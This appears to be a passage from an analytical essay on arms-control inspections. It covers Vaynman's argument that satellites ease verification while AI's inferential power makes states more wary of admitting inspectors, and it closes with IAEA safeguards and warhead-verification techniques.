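States may allow fewer inspections if inspectors can learn more from each one. Vaynman, building on earlier work with Andrew Coe, argues that arms control involves a trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the same information can help an enemy. For example, to prove that its bases contain no banned weapons, a state has to reveal where the bases are, which makes them possible targets.

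Satellites largely avoid this problem because they need no permission and collect the same images whether or not there is an agreement. They can also make inspections easier to accept, since a state loses little by showing inspectors a site that others have already seen from above. Vaynman therefore expects small satellites to make agreements more likely.

She expects AI to make them less likely, although it also helps governments analyse what they collect from outside. The difficulty is achieving what she calls "demonstrable control", which means the inspected state can verify what the inspectors are able to learn. It can check where a camera points and how sharp the pictures are, but it can't easily check what an AI model might work out by combining those pictures with other intelligence. The inspecting government could reveal how its model works, but this might expose secrets, and even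 its own experts may be unable to explain the model fully.

Since Vaynman wrote this in 2021, AI has become much better at drawing conclusions from scattered information, which gives states more reason to worry.

Her argument is about agreements between rivals, but most states without nuclear weapons have already accepted IAEA safeguards. The same fear could still discourage them from joining the Additional Protocol or admitting inspectors quickly. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after Iran declared its Isfahan plant. That timing may make other governments more wary of inspections, even if inspectors' information played no part in the attack.

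A loss of access could cancel the benefit of better detection. In the earlier example of a 24-month programme, the chance of discovery in time was 59 percent with a six-month response. It would still be 59 percent if AI raised the detection hazard by half but disputes over access doubled the response time to a year.

Inspectors could reduce the problem with equipment that confirms a fact without revealing anything else. Researchers have worked on methods that would let a host prove an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Older tools can also be easier to accept because both sides understand them. Vaynman suspects that cameras and human eyes may remain the main tools of arms control.

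States do not always object to AI in inspections. European inspectors are already introducing AI software to review surveillance footage, though EU members have little reason to fear spying by their own safeguards authority. The evidence against Vaynman's argument would be stronger if governments that distrust each other accepted AI-assisted inspections, or if states that have long refused the Additional Protocol joined it as these tools spread.
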